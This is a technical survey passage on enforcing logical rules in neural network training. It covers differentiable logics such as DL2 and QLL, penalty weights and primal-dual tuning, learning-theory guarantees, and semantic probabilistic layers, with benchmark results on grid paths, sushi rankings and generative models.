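Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built a differentiable logic around comparisons between numbers. A network's outputs are already numbers, so there is no need to convert them into truth values. The translation is short:

- "s ≤ t" becomes the larger of s − t and 0, which is the distance by which the comparison fails.
- "And" becomes a sum of losses.
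- "Or" becomes a product of losses.
- "Not" moves inwards until it reaches a comparison, which it reverses. For example, "not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s".

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only when every term is zero, and a product is zero when at least one factor is zero. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the rule holds.

The driving rule can be written as "green ≤ 0.5, or clear ≤ 0.5, or forward ≥ 0.5". With the earlier outputs, the three distances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the loss is their product, 0.024. The loss is zero exactly when at least one comparison holds, which avoids the Łukasiewicz problem of a prediction breaking the rule with zero loss. Fischer and colleagues give another example, in which two variables must both equal 1 and both start at 0.2. The Łukasiewicz "and" has no gradient there, while minimizing the DL2 loss increases both variables.

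However, the scale of the numbers affects the loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) note in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that the loss for 21,000 ≤ 20,000 is a thousand times as large as the loss for 21 ≤ 20, although the relative error is the same.

Since a loss of zero covers only the inputs checked in training, Fischer and colleagues also trained on inputs outside the training set. For a rule that should hold everywhere near each training image, they repeated three steps:

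1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Near each one, use gradient descent on the loss of the *negated* rule to look for an input that breaks the rule. If the search leaves the permitted neighbourhood, move the point back to the nearest place inside it.
3. Update the network to reduce the rule's loss at the points found.

The search keeps adapting to the network's current weaknesses, so it is a stricter test than checking a fixed set of points. It is also slow. Fischer and colleagues put the overhead at roughly ten times the normal training time, but in their timings for one MNIST rule, each pass through the data took 866 seconds instead of 14, about sixty times as long.

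Their results on Fashion-MNIST show how much the outcome depends on the rule:

| Rule | Accuracy, no penalty | Satisfaction rate, no penalty | Accuracy, DL2 | Satisfaction rate, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby images keep a high score for the correct class | 92.6% | 0% | 92.9% | 99.9% |
| Outputs change slowly between pairs of images in the data | 92.7% | 5.6% | 89.1% | 99.8% |
| Outputs change slowly between all points near such pairs | 92.8% | 0% | 81.1% | 98.6% |
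| Predictions for blends of two images are blends of their predictions | 88.6% | 21.2% | 87.8% | 53.2% |

The first rule did not reduce accuracy, the third reduced it by almost 12 percentage points, and the network often broke the last one even after training. How often a network obeys a rule can depend on which inputs one checks. One rule on CIFAR-10 required images of cars to score higher for "truck" than for "dog", along with several similar comparisons. A network trained without the penalty obeyed it on 93.7% of test images, but on only 50.5% when the rule also had to hold in the neighbourhood of each image, with a wider margin between the scores. With the penalty, both rates exceeded 99%.

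Two other experiments used little or no labelled data. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the network had labels for a fifth of the data. The rule required each group of related classes, such as "people", to have a total probability close to 0 or 1. With the rule, the share of test images that satisfied it rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, and accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%. In the other experiment, a network learned to compute distances in small random graphs from rules alone, such as that neighbouring points differ by at most one step. Its mean squared error on new graphs was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct answers. The distance rules could nearly replace the labels because they determine most of the answer, which is rarely true of rules such as "every shark is a fish".

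### Comparisons on the same tasks

The 2023 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues tested DL2 and several fuzzy logics with the same networks and rules. They used only part of each dataset and made 10% of the labels wrong, so that the rules would have something to add. One rule on CIFAR-10 was that if the network gives "car" a probability of at least 10%, "truck" must be at least as probable as "dog". Fashion-MNIST had similar rules about clothing. These are the results for DL2 and the three "if-then" formulas from the first table:

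| Penalty | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST satisfaction rate | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 84.3% | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 77.9% | 89.2% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| Product | 76.8% | 92.6% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Gödel | 75.4% | 80.6% | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6% | 97.3% | 76.1% | 87.8% |

The product version offered the best balance of the four. Models trained with the Łukasiewicz version satisfied the rules most often but lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, where the Gödel penalty led to more violations than no penalty. The choice of logic mattered much less on a third task, recognizing German traffic signs, where DL2 and four fuzzy versions of "and" all raised the satisfaction rate from 50% to between 74% and 78%.

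These rankings are sensitive to the penalty weight. Flinkow and colleagues chose a separate weight for each combination of logic and task, with values from 0.4 to 10. They warn that a poorly chosen weight can make an operator that should do badly beat one that should do well, and they suspect that a poor choice explains DL2's weak result on CIFAR-10.

The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues set the weight automatically, by balancing the size of the two gradients, and used a stricter test. A search that finds no violation near an image doesn't prove that there is none. They therefore ran a verifier, a program that can prove that a network obeys a rule at every point in a region. They also introduced a new differentiable logic, Quantitative Linear Logic or QLL. For two losses a and b, one of its versions of "and" is

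(1/p) log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

This conjunction is close to the larger of the two losses when p is large, but both parts always receive some gradient. With p = 1 and losses of 2 and 1, about 73% of the gradient goes to the first loss and 27% to the second. Consistent with the theorem, it does not satisfy the requirement that "A and A" equal A.

One rule required a network's classification to be robust to small changes in the image. Networks trained with QLL provably satisfied it in 46% of cases on MNIST and 23% on Fashion-MNIST, while DL2 reached 10% at most. The four fuzzy logics, a logic adapted from rules about signals over time, and ordinary training all scored 0%. A looser rule allowed the network to confuse classes within a broad group, such as two kinds of footwear, but not to confuse footwear with clothing. On this rule, QLL reached 97%, DL2 31% and the signal logic at most 28%.

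The differences are large, but so is the variation. QLL's 46% had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and DL2's 10% had one of 22. The results also come from the team that designed QLL, and the tests used small images. Still, the proofs cover every point in a neighbourhood of each test image, which is much stronger evidence about new inputs than a satisfaction rate on the images alone.

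However, the verifier checked the same formula the network had been trained on. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which training for one kind of robustness did not necessarily produce another, even though both concerned small changes to the same inputs.

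## The weight of the penalty and what learning theory guarantees

The rankings of the differentiable logics depended partly on the penalty weight λ, because training minimizes the sum of the prediction loss and the λ-weighted logical loss. If the labels agree with the rule and the network is flexible enough, it can make both losses small, and λ hardly matters. Otherwise, reducing one loss can increase the other, and λ affects the trade-off.

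Suppose the driving network is certain that the light is green and the road is clear, but in 20% of such training examples the human driver stayed put. Let p be the probability it gives to "forward". The task loss is lowest at p = 0.8, while the semantic loss, −log p, keeps falling until p = 1. Their weighted sum is lowest at

p = (0.8 + λ) / (1 + λ)

The probability of breaking the rule is therefore 0.2/(1 + λ), which is 20% without a penalty, 10% at λ = 1 and 2% at λ = 9. No finite weight brings it to zero. Whether the compromise is an improvement depends on why the drivers didn't move. The penalty corrects bad labels if they were looking at their phones, but if they were letting an ambulance pass, an exception the rule doesn't include, it trains the network to drive into the ambulance's path.

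### Choosing λ by hand

The usual way to choose λ is to train with several values and keep the one that works best on validation data. The values in the experiments described so far range from 0.005 to 10, but they mean little on their own because λ also converts between the scales of the two losses. Adding up the penalties of 1,000 rules instead of averaging them has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1,000.

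Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue against using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. A weight sets the trade-off between the two losses, so you can find out how much violation it produces only by training the network. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. They also note that lowering λ can look like routine tuning when it relaxes a safety requirement.

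Sometimes no penalty weight gives the desired trade-off between task loss and rule violation. In a simplified version of their example, the lowest task loss achievable with a violation of v is √(1 − v²), which is 1 at v = 0, about 0.87 at v = 0.5 and 0 at v = 1. Someone willing to accept a violation of 0.5 would want the solution at v = 0.5. But no weight λ gives that solution, because the total loss, √(1 − v²) + λv, is lowest at v = 1 for every λ below 1 and at v = 0 for every λ above 1. This is less of a problem for a rule that should always hold, since the target is then zero violation, but a weight that achieves it may greatly reduce accuracy.

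### Letting training adjust the weights

Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, gave each rule its own weight and adjusted the weights during training:

1. Train on the task loss alone for a while, with every weight at 0.
2. Measure how much the network violates each rule on a batch of examples, and raise that rule's weight in proportion.
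3. Train the network with the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, allowing more training between successive changes to the weights.

If the step size is 2 and two rules have violations of 0.30 and 0.02, their weights rise from zero to 0.60 and 0.04. A rule that the network already satisfies therefore interferes little with the task. The name "primal-dual" comes from optimization theory, where the network's parameters are the primal variables and the rules' weights are the dual variables.

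In this version the weights never fall, because a violation is never negative. With the conflicting labels in the driving example, the violation would never reach zero, and the weight would keep rising until training stopped. Ramirez and colleagues describe a version with a permitted level of violation. The weight rises when the network exceeds that level and falls when the network is safely below it. They tested this on a task where the average probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but the adjustable weight did for a wide range of step sizes. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) applies primal-dual training to a generative model, with a chosen satisfaction rate as the target.

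Nandwani and colleagues proved that their procedure converges to a local solution, but that solution need not satisfy the rules, and thousands of violations remained in the test data for one of their tasks. A fixed weight performed about as well as the adjustable ones, but only after an extensive search, and its best value was the average of the weights that primal-dual training had found. The main benefit of primal-dual training in that comparison was therefore that it found λ with less searching.

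*Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2023) used a similar procedure to fine-tune RoBERTa, an early language model, on questions about uncertain rules. For example, "usually, if someone is big then they are green" meant that the probability of "green" should be 0.9 times that of "big". The final weights indicated which rules were hardest to satisfy.

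The share of answers within one percentage point of the correct probability rose from 20% to 41% for a model trained on chains of up to three reasoning steps, but stayed at 38% for a model trained on single steps. The three-step model's average answer fell from 52% to 45%. Nafar and colleagues explain that lower probabilities reduce the penalty even when the answers are wrong, because both sides of the equation shrink.

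### What a given weight guarantees

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, worked out how much violation a given λ permits. They defined the task risk as the average probability that a model gives to wrong labels, and the violation as the average probability that it gives to labels that break the rule. Both lie between 0 and 1. For the model that minimizes risk + λ × violation, they proved that

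violation ≤ 1/λ + u

where u is the lowest violation that any model in the class can reach. The proof compares this model with the most obedient one. The most obedient model has a risk of at most 1 and a violation of at most u, so its total is at most 1 + λu. The penalized model has the lowest total, so its total can't be larger, and neither can λ × violation, which is only part of it. Dividing by λ gives the bound. With λ = 10 and u = 0, the violation can be at most 10%.

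The price is a possible increase in task risk:

added risk ≤ λ × (violation of the most accurate model − violation of the most obedient model)

If the most accurate model breaks the rule 2% of the time and the model that follows it best never does, the added risk at λ = 10 can reach 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The model trained with the penalty could then give wrong labels 20 percentage points more probability than the most accurate model does.

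The first bound is of no use in this example. A penalized model never has a higher violation than the most accurate model, since it would then have more violation and no less risk, so its violation is at most 2% even without the bound. Guaranteeing 1% from the formula would require λ = 100, and the limit on the added risk would then be 2, which is uninformative because risk can't exceed 1.

The same proof gives a tighter bound if the model with the lowest violation is nearly as accurate as the most accurate one. The difference between their risks then replaces the 1 in 1/λ. If that difference is 0.05, the violation at λ = 10 is at most 0.5%, and the added risk is at most 0.05.

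These results describe a model that minimizes the total exactly, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find. They also assume the task loss can't exceed 1, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. And they don't translate directly into a satisfaction rate, because a model that gives a forbidden label 0.4 and three permitted labels 0.2 each has a violation of only 0.4, even though its top choice breaks the rule.

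### How a true rule can make the model worse

Suppose a photograph shows a shark, and the rule, which is correct, requires the label to be a kind of fish. The class contains only two models:

| Model | Shark | Ray | Chair | Task risk | Violation | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Without a penalty, training selects A. With λ = 1 it selects B, which gives the correct answer less probability but moves most of the probability A gave "chair" to "ray", another fish. Wang and colleagues used a similar construction to show that the added risk can reach its limit even when the rule is always true. The bias disappears if the most accurate model also violates the rule least, which is more likely with a flexible network. For example, if a model gave "shark" a probability of 1, training would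 select it at any λ.

The penalty can narrow the gap between training and test error. A very flexible class of models will include some that fit the training labels by coincidence. The penalty excludes models that heavily violate the rules, so fewer remain that could fit by coincidence. Unlabelled data are enough to identify which models to exclude.

The size of this benefit depends on the rule. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the rule excludes one of a linear classifier's classes. With ten classes, their formula lowers the limit on the model's complexity by at most 2.6%. The benefit is larger when few models come close to the minimum violation of the rule.

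A larger λ also requires more unlabelled data, because it magnifies any error in estimating the violation. One term in their error bound is λ times a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled examples. Keeping that term below 0.05 with 94% confidence takes about 4,200 examples at λ = 1 and about 424,000 at λ = 10.

### When to apply the rule at prediction time

Constrained inference applies the rule when the model makes a prediction, and its strict form is a kind of hard enforcement. In the fish example, ruling out "chair" would raise model A's probability for "shark" from 0.70 to 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88, and model B's only from 0.60 to 0.63. Model A would then be far better, although it was rejected during training because of the penalty.

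Wang and colleagues proved that, for a rule that is always true, strict enforcement lowers the cross-entropy loss by exactly the model's semantic loss. For model A that is −log 0.80, or about 0.22. A model that violates the rule more therefore gains more from enforcement, whereas under a penalty the violation counts against it. If the rule is also enforced during training, the objective becomes the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss, whereas the usual penalty adds the semantic loss.

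When a rule has exceptions, constrained inference can still lower the loss at some strength, but only if the model breaks the rule more often than the true labels do. Strict enforcement is risky because it gives zero probability to any correct label that breaks the rule. A large training penalty can also leave nothing for constrained inference to improve. If 5% of true labels break the rule and at least one available model never does, this happens once the penalty weight λ reaches 20.

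Constrained inference doesn't simplify the class of models, so it doesn't affect the gap between training and test error the way the penalty does. Wang and colleagues show that combining the two can remove the bias the penalty introduces. But under strict enforcement every model obeys the rule, so the penalty no longer excludes any models. Where the rule is reliable and takes little computation to enforce, their results favour enforcing it. The case for a penalty is strongest when labels are scarce, unlabelled data are plentiful and the rule excludes many models.

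### From training examples to new ones

Standard learning theory can guarantee that the total loss on new data will be similar to the training loss. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, point out that this guarantee doesn't cover the rule separately, since a low task loss can offset a large penalty in the total. They therefore defined a stricter standard that requires a learner to come close to the best achievable task loss and also almost satisfy the constraints on new data.

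They proved that any class of models that can be learned in the ordinary sense can also be learned in this one. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the flexibility of the class, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the tolerated error takes four times as many examples. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best model that meets the constraints on the training data, which is difficult for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro proved a weaker result for a primal-dual method, assuming that each round of training comes close to the minimum.

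One test of the method used a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Changing the recorded gender altered about 8% of the ordinary network's predictions on test data. With a constraint on how much the predictions could differ, over 99% of them were insensitive to the change.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, reduced the dependence on model flexibility by training the network on one part of the data and adjusting the penalty weights on the rest, the validation data. The difference between the violations on the validation data and on new data then depends mainly on the number of constraints and the size of the validation set. With 10,000 validation examples, losses between 0 and 1, and an optimization tolerance of 0.01, their formula gives a difference of at most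 about 2 percentage points for one constraint, or 6 for ten, with 95% confidence.

The guarantee applies to a random mixture of models from different stages of training, and the proofs rely on assumptions that neural networks don't meet. In experiments with simpler versions of the algorithm, Cotter and colleagues still found that splitting the data brought test results closer to the required level. The largest networks benefited most, but splitting the data also slightly reduced accuracy.

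A simpler way to check a single finished network is to test it on inputs that played no part in training or tuning. If it obeys the rule on every one of 10,000 such inputs, its violation rate on the distribution they came from is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Most rules can be checked this way without labels.

An average violation rate can hide a serious failure. A driving network with a 2% violation rate might break the rule at random, or every time at one junction. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that must hold on essentially every input from the distribution, and gives each training example its own weight. In this setting, rare inputs can make learning very slow.

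In their example, a number θ should be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value x that might occur. Since x can come arbitrarily close to 0, the right answer is 0, but a learner that sees N samples will choose the smallest one. The probability that a new value breaks the constraint is then only 1/(N + 1). But if values near 0 are extremely rare, θ may still be far from 0, and increasing the samples from a thousand to a million only about halves that distance. Boero and colleagues suggest capping the weights, which makes learning more reliable by relaxing the constraint on a few of the hardest examples.

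### Inputs from a different source

All of these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, or as the data used to impose the constraint. They don't apply to inputs from a different distribution. Suppose the driving network always satisfies its rule by day and always violates it at night. If night-time photographs make up 1% of the training distribution but 60% of the photographs after deployment, the violation rate rises from 1% to 60%.

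If the change only affects how common each kind of input is, and no kind becomes more than w times as common, the violation rate can increase by a factor of at most w, which is 60 in this case. No such limit applies to inputs that could never have occurred in training.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) derives an error bound that still works when the old and new data don't fully overlap. The bound covers many loss functions but does not address rule penalties specifically. Applying it to a rule would require treating the rule's violation as the loss and checking that this loss meets the bound's conditions.

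Another option is to include the new source in training. Chamon and Ribeiro's theory allows each constraint to have its own distribution, as long as the learner can sample from it. They used this to train an image classifier on clothing pictures that an algorithm had altered to cause mistakes. An ordinary network classified 93.5% of the original test images correctly, but none after a small alteration. The constrained networks were more robust, but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. For the driving rule, one could collect unlabelled night-time photographs and apply the penalty to them as well. Any resulting guarantee would cover similar night-time photographs, but not photographs taken in fog.

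## Structured prediction: how often held-out outputs obey the rule

Neural networks rarely meet the conditions for the theoretical guarantees, so researchers have to measure how often a trained network obeys its rule on new inputs. Much of the evidence comes from structured prediction, in which a network predicts many related values at once. To predict a route through a grid, for example, a network predicts whether each connection is part of the route, and a single wrong prediction can break the route. Networks trained without the rule may violate it on almost every input, so a penalty could improve compliance a lot.

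### Grid paths and sushi rankings

Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on two tasks of this kind. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid. The full grid has 24 connections between neighbouring points, and each example was missing a random third of them. The network had 40 binary inputs: 16 marked the endpoints and 24 showed which connections were missing. Its 24 outputs showed which connections the path used.

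The rule required these connections to form a single path between the endpoints, but the path didn't have to be the shortest. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the rule also didn't account for the missing connections, so a path that used one could apparently still count as valid.

The experiment used 1,600 generated examples, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. A penalty weight of 0.5 was chosen using the validation examples.

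The second task used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. The network had to predict how a person ranked four types of sushi from the same person's ranking of six others. It had 16 outputs, one for each combination of a type and a position. The rule required every type to have exactly one position and every position to have exactly one type. The penalty weight was 0.25.

| Share of test results | Grid, no penalty | Grid, with penalty | Sushi, no penalty | Sushi, with penalty |
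|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output obeys the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Whole output is correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Individual values are correct | 85.9% | 83.1% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The penalty affected predictions on new inputs. There are over 700,000 ways to remove 8 of 24 connections, so the networks could hardly have memorized the test grids. But the test examples came from the same random process as the training examples, and a 4 × 4 grid has only 120 pairs of endpoints, so each pair appeared about eight times in training on average. The experiment shows partial transfer to new inputs of the same kind. It provides no evidence about larger grids or longer rankings, since a network with 24 outputs can't represent a path through a larger grid.

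Most of the additional valid paths were wrong. For every 100 test grids, the penalty produced about 63 more valid paths but only 23 more correct ones. Of the few valid paths produced without the penalty, 80% were correct, compared with 41% of those produced with it. This is understandable because the rule permits any path between the endpoints, and only the labels identify the shortest one.

In the sushi task, accuracy on individual values also makes the network trained without a penalty look better than it was. A correct ranking sets 4 of the 16 outputs to true, so a network that set every output to false would get 75% of them right, almost the same as the 75.8% this network scored. A valid ranking with two types swapped also scores 75%, and one with more mistakes scores less. A network that starts producing complete rankings can therefore score lower on this measure even as its predictions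 become more useful. Choosing one of the 24 possible rankings at random would get the whole ranking right 4.2% of the time, more often than the network without the penalty, which did so 1.0% of the time.

### Smaller gains on most other tasks

The broadest recent evidence comes from the 18 tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in October 2026. With the correct formula and a penalty weight of 1, the semantic loss raised the satisfaction rate by an average of about 9 percentage points. The median gain was about 3 points, and one task, Sushi, accounted for more than half of the total gain.

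Some tasks had little room for improvement, but the penalty often left many violations in the others. Seven of the 18 networks had satisfaction rates below 0.70 without the penalty, and two of those seven were still below 0.25 with it. Only two of the 18 reached 1.00 after rounding when trained with the penalty, and both had rates of at least 0.99 without it.

Sudoku was one of the hardest cases. The satisfaction rate rose from 0.11 to 0.23 with the standard formula, and to 0.26 and 0.42 with equivalent formulas written by two language models. Equivalent formulas have the same semantic loss, so the logic can't explain this spread. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.1, but the gap between 0.23 and 0.42 is large even for averages of five runs. How the formulas were entered into the training program may also have affected the results.

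Results are similar for finding paths on larger maps. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained an image network to find the lowest-weight route across 12 × 12 terrain maps from the game Warcraft II. The semantic loss increased the share of valid routes only from 56.9% to 61.2%. On the corresponding task in Bortolotti and colleagues' collection, the increase was from 0.86 to 0.91. The increase from 7% to 70% on the small grid therefore doesn't reliably predict the same penalty's effect on other tasks.

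Results can differ considerably on the same task. With the semantic loss, Xu and colleagues reported 69.9% valid paths and 55.3% valid sushi rankings. Ahmed and colleagues repeated both tests and reported 75.2% and 69.8%. Bortolotti and colleagues reported 88% valid sushi rankings, but they used a penalty weight four times as large as the original, which may explain part of the difference.

### A layer that obeys the rule by construction

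The semantic probabilistic layer, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces the last layer of a network. For an input x, it gives each complete output y the probability

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's learned distribution over complete outputs, c is 1 if the output obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of permitted outputs under q.

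In the earlier example of the exactly-one rule, outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 gave the three permitted assignments probabilities of 0.336, 0.096 and 0.056, which add up to 0.488. The layer divides each by 0.488 to get 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11, and gives every other assignment a probability of zero. The semantic loss for these outputs is the negative logarithm of 0.488. Training with this loss as a penalty tends to increase that sum, while the layer divides by it both in training and in use.

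The calculation has four stages:

1. The network turns the input into a set of features, and a small additional network turns the features into the parameters of q.
2. A compiler turns the rule into a circuit for c, as it does for the semantic loss.
3. The layer multiplies q by c and adds up the result over all outputs to find Z. If both are circuits that split up the variables in the same way, this takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.
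4. Training maximizes the probability of the correct output. In use, the layer returns the most probable permitted output, or an approximation to it that also obeys the rule.

The distribution q can capture dependence between the outputs if it is a weighted mixture of distributions that each treat them as independent. A mixture of two can represent the uncertain traffic light from the discussion of the semantic loss, with one component for "red alone" and one for "green alone", each with a weight of one half.

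Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with the semantic loss, and with the semantic loss plus the entropy penalty from *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022), which encourages the network to settle on one valid output:

| Method | Grid, valid | Grid, correct | Sushi, valid | Sushi, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 69.8% | 15.0% |
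| Semantic loss and entropy penalty | 91.6% | 30.1% | 96.0% | 18.2% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 20.8% |

The entropy penalty eliminated most of the remaining violations, so a soft method can make outputs obey the rule almost every time on these tasks. But the share of correct outputs rose by only 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points, so many of the newly valid outputs must still have been wrong.

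The layer had the most correct outputs on both tasks. Its advantage was larger on the Warcraft maps, where it found the exact route 78.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the semantic loss. Its accuracy on individual map squares was slightly lower than the semantic loss's, at 96.3% compared with 97.7%. When the layer's route is wrong, it is still a complete route, and it may differ from the correct one in many squares.

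These gains come partly from enforcing the rule and partly from how the layer changes the network's representation of connections between outputs. Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with an older one that also guarantees obedience, on 12 tasks with hierarchies of labels. Both always obeyed the rule, but on a task of classifying microscopic algae, the new layer got 58.7% of outputs fully correct and the older one got 48.2%.

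The results of Bortolotti and colleagues are more mixed. The layer's satisfaction rate with the correct formula was 1.00 on every task, but its F1 score was higher than that of the semantic loss on seven tasks, lower on four and the same on seven:

| Task | Satisfaction rate, no rule | Satisfaction rate, penalty | F1, no rule | F1, penalty | F1, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
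| warcraft | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| mn-mul-bin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| sudoku | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| cifar100 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

On mn-mul-bin, a task of multiplying handwritten digits, the network without the rule already obeyed it 99% of the time. With the layer, F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.98. Removing the last 1% of violations can't explain that increase, so some other feature of the layer must be responsible. On CIFAR-100, the layer obeyed the rule every time but was much worse at predicting the labels.

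The guarantee also covers only the formula that the layer receives. When Bortolotti and colleagues gave language models less detailed descriptions of the rules, one model wrote a formula for the driving dataset road-r that conflicted with the correct one. The layer enforced this formula, and every prediction broke the correct rule. The same formula used as a penalty lowered the satisfaction rate from 0.65 to about 0.37.

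How the formula is written can matter too. On Sudoku, formulas written from the less detailed descriptions were equivalent to the correct one, but the layer's F1 score was 0.23 to 0.49 lower with these formulas than with the standard version. With the same formulas, the semantic loss still improved on the network without a rule.

The layer can also learn part of a rule from the labels. For CIFAR-10, one formula permitted about 19 times as many assignments as the correct one, so the layer could have broken the correct rule, but its test predictions satisfied it essentially every time. Like the other results in this collection, this one comes from familiar kinds of data, and the labels may be a less reliable guide elsewhere.

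### Do soft penalties rule out exact validity?

In most experiments so far, soft penalties have fallen short of full satisfaction, but that doesn't mean they always must. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, argue more strongly that the obstacle is "a property of soft satisfaction itself", which is why they did not test every kind of soft loss.

Their work concerns generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network generates synthetic records and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each record is a row of numbers, such as the properties of a molecule. One rule requires a molecule's internal energy at room temperature, U, to be greater than its energy at absolute zero, U₀. Another requires one energy to equal exactly the sum of two other quantities.

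They proved that if a generator's outputs have a continuous distribution over all combinations of values, the probability of satisfying an equality exactly is zero, just as a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width. No penalty can change this as long as the distribution stays continuous in that sense.

However, the proof rules out a possible solution by assumption. A generator could learn to compute the first energy as the sum of the other two quantities, and all its outputs would then satisfy the equality exactly. A penalty on the difference between the two sides would favour this solution. Gradient descent would probably only get close to it, so the result reasonably describes what to expect in practice. It is then more useful to measure how close the outputs get, and Upreti and Belle themselves count the equality as satisfied if the error is at most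 0.05 in the units of the data.

The result doesn't apply to yes-or-no outputs. The sushi network's 16 outputs have only 65,536 possible combinations, and a network can assign all of the probability to the valid ones. In a 2024 overview, Ahmed and colleagues describe constrained adversarial networks, which extend the semantic loss to generators. The proof doesn't rule out such a generator always producing valid structures.

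For inequalities, the argument is about gradients. The penalty that Upreti and Belle analyse gives the rule U > U₀ the truth value

σ((U − U₀) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s controls how gradual the rise is. In one of their chemistry datasets, the difference between U and U₀ varies about 90,000 times less than the energies themselves. A generator that gets each energy roughly right will therefore often put them in the wrong order, usually by an amount far larger than s.

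The logistic function is almost flat when U is far below U₀. Its gradient is 0.25/s when U equals U₀, but only about 0.000045/s when U is too small by 10s, and practically zero for larger violations. Upreti and Belle proved that only a small share of the generated records get a useful gradient, and that this share shrinks in proportion to the ratio between the two scales.

This convincingly explains why their penalty fails, but other soft penalties don't have the same flaw. The DL2 loss for this rule is the distance by which U falls short of U₀, and its gradient has the same size for every violation, however large. Taking the negative logarithm of the logistic truth value would also give large violations a gradient of about 1/s. Upreti and Belle mention DL2 and the semantic loss among the methods their argument covers, but they tested only the logistic score.

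They tried that score in the generator's loss, as a weight in training the other network, and as an additional input to that network. It worked best in the generator's loss. The share of orderings that held rose from 49% to 58% on the chemistry dataset with the energies above, and from 53% to 59% on a second chemistry dataset. These results show that a badly scaled penalty can be nearly useless, a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

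A penalty with better gradients might still produce unrealistic records. A generator could satisfy U > U₀ with a difference a thousand times too large, and the other network might not detect the error because it would still be small compared with the energies themselves.

Upreti and Belle found a similar problem with hard enforcement, using a layer that moves each invalid value to the nearest permitted one. Every record was valid, but nearly all the differences between U and U₀ were practically zero. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely separate distributions), the mismatch with the real differences was 1.00 on that dataset.

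Their own method builds the rule into the way the generator computes its output. The generator produces U₀ and another number, z, and sets

U = U₀ + log(1 + eᶻ)

The last term is always positive, so the order is always correct, and the network can learn a realistic size for the difference directly. The mismatch fell to 0.04. For equalities, the generator calculates one quantity from the others. There is little reason to use a penalty in a case like this, since the rule is easy to build in and guaranteeing it has almost no drawbacks.

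### Does training put the rule in the weights?

The valid paths on the small grid show that a network's weights can hold at least some of a rule's effect. To find out how much, one can apply the rule again when the trained network makes predictions. If the network has already learned the rule, its predictions should change very little.

Hu and colleagues made this comparison with the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B. They used distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher, instead of adding a fixed penalty to the loss. As with a penalty, the rule affects the student only through training.

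This formula turns the student's prediction into the teacher's:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(−C × (1 − r(x, y)))

Here p is the student's probability for sentiment y, r is how well y agrees with the rule, and C is 6. In the simplest version, r is the probability the student gives y when it reads only the part after "but". Suppose the student rates "The acting is superb, but the plot makes no sense" as positive with probability 0.6, but rates "the plot makes no sense" alone as positive with probability 0.1. The teacher's probability for "positive" is then about 0.01. Training moves the student towards the teacher's answer, which gets more weight as training goes on.

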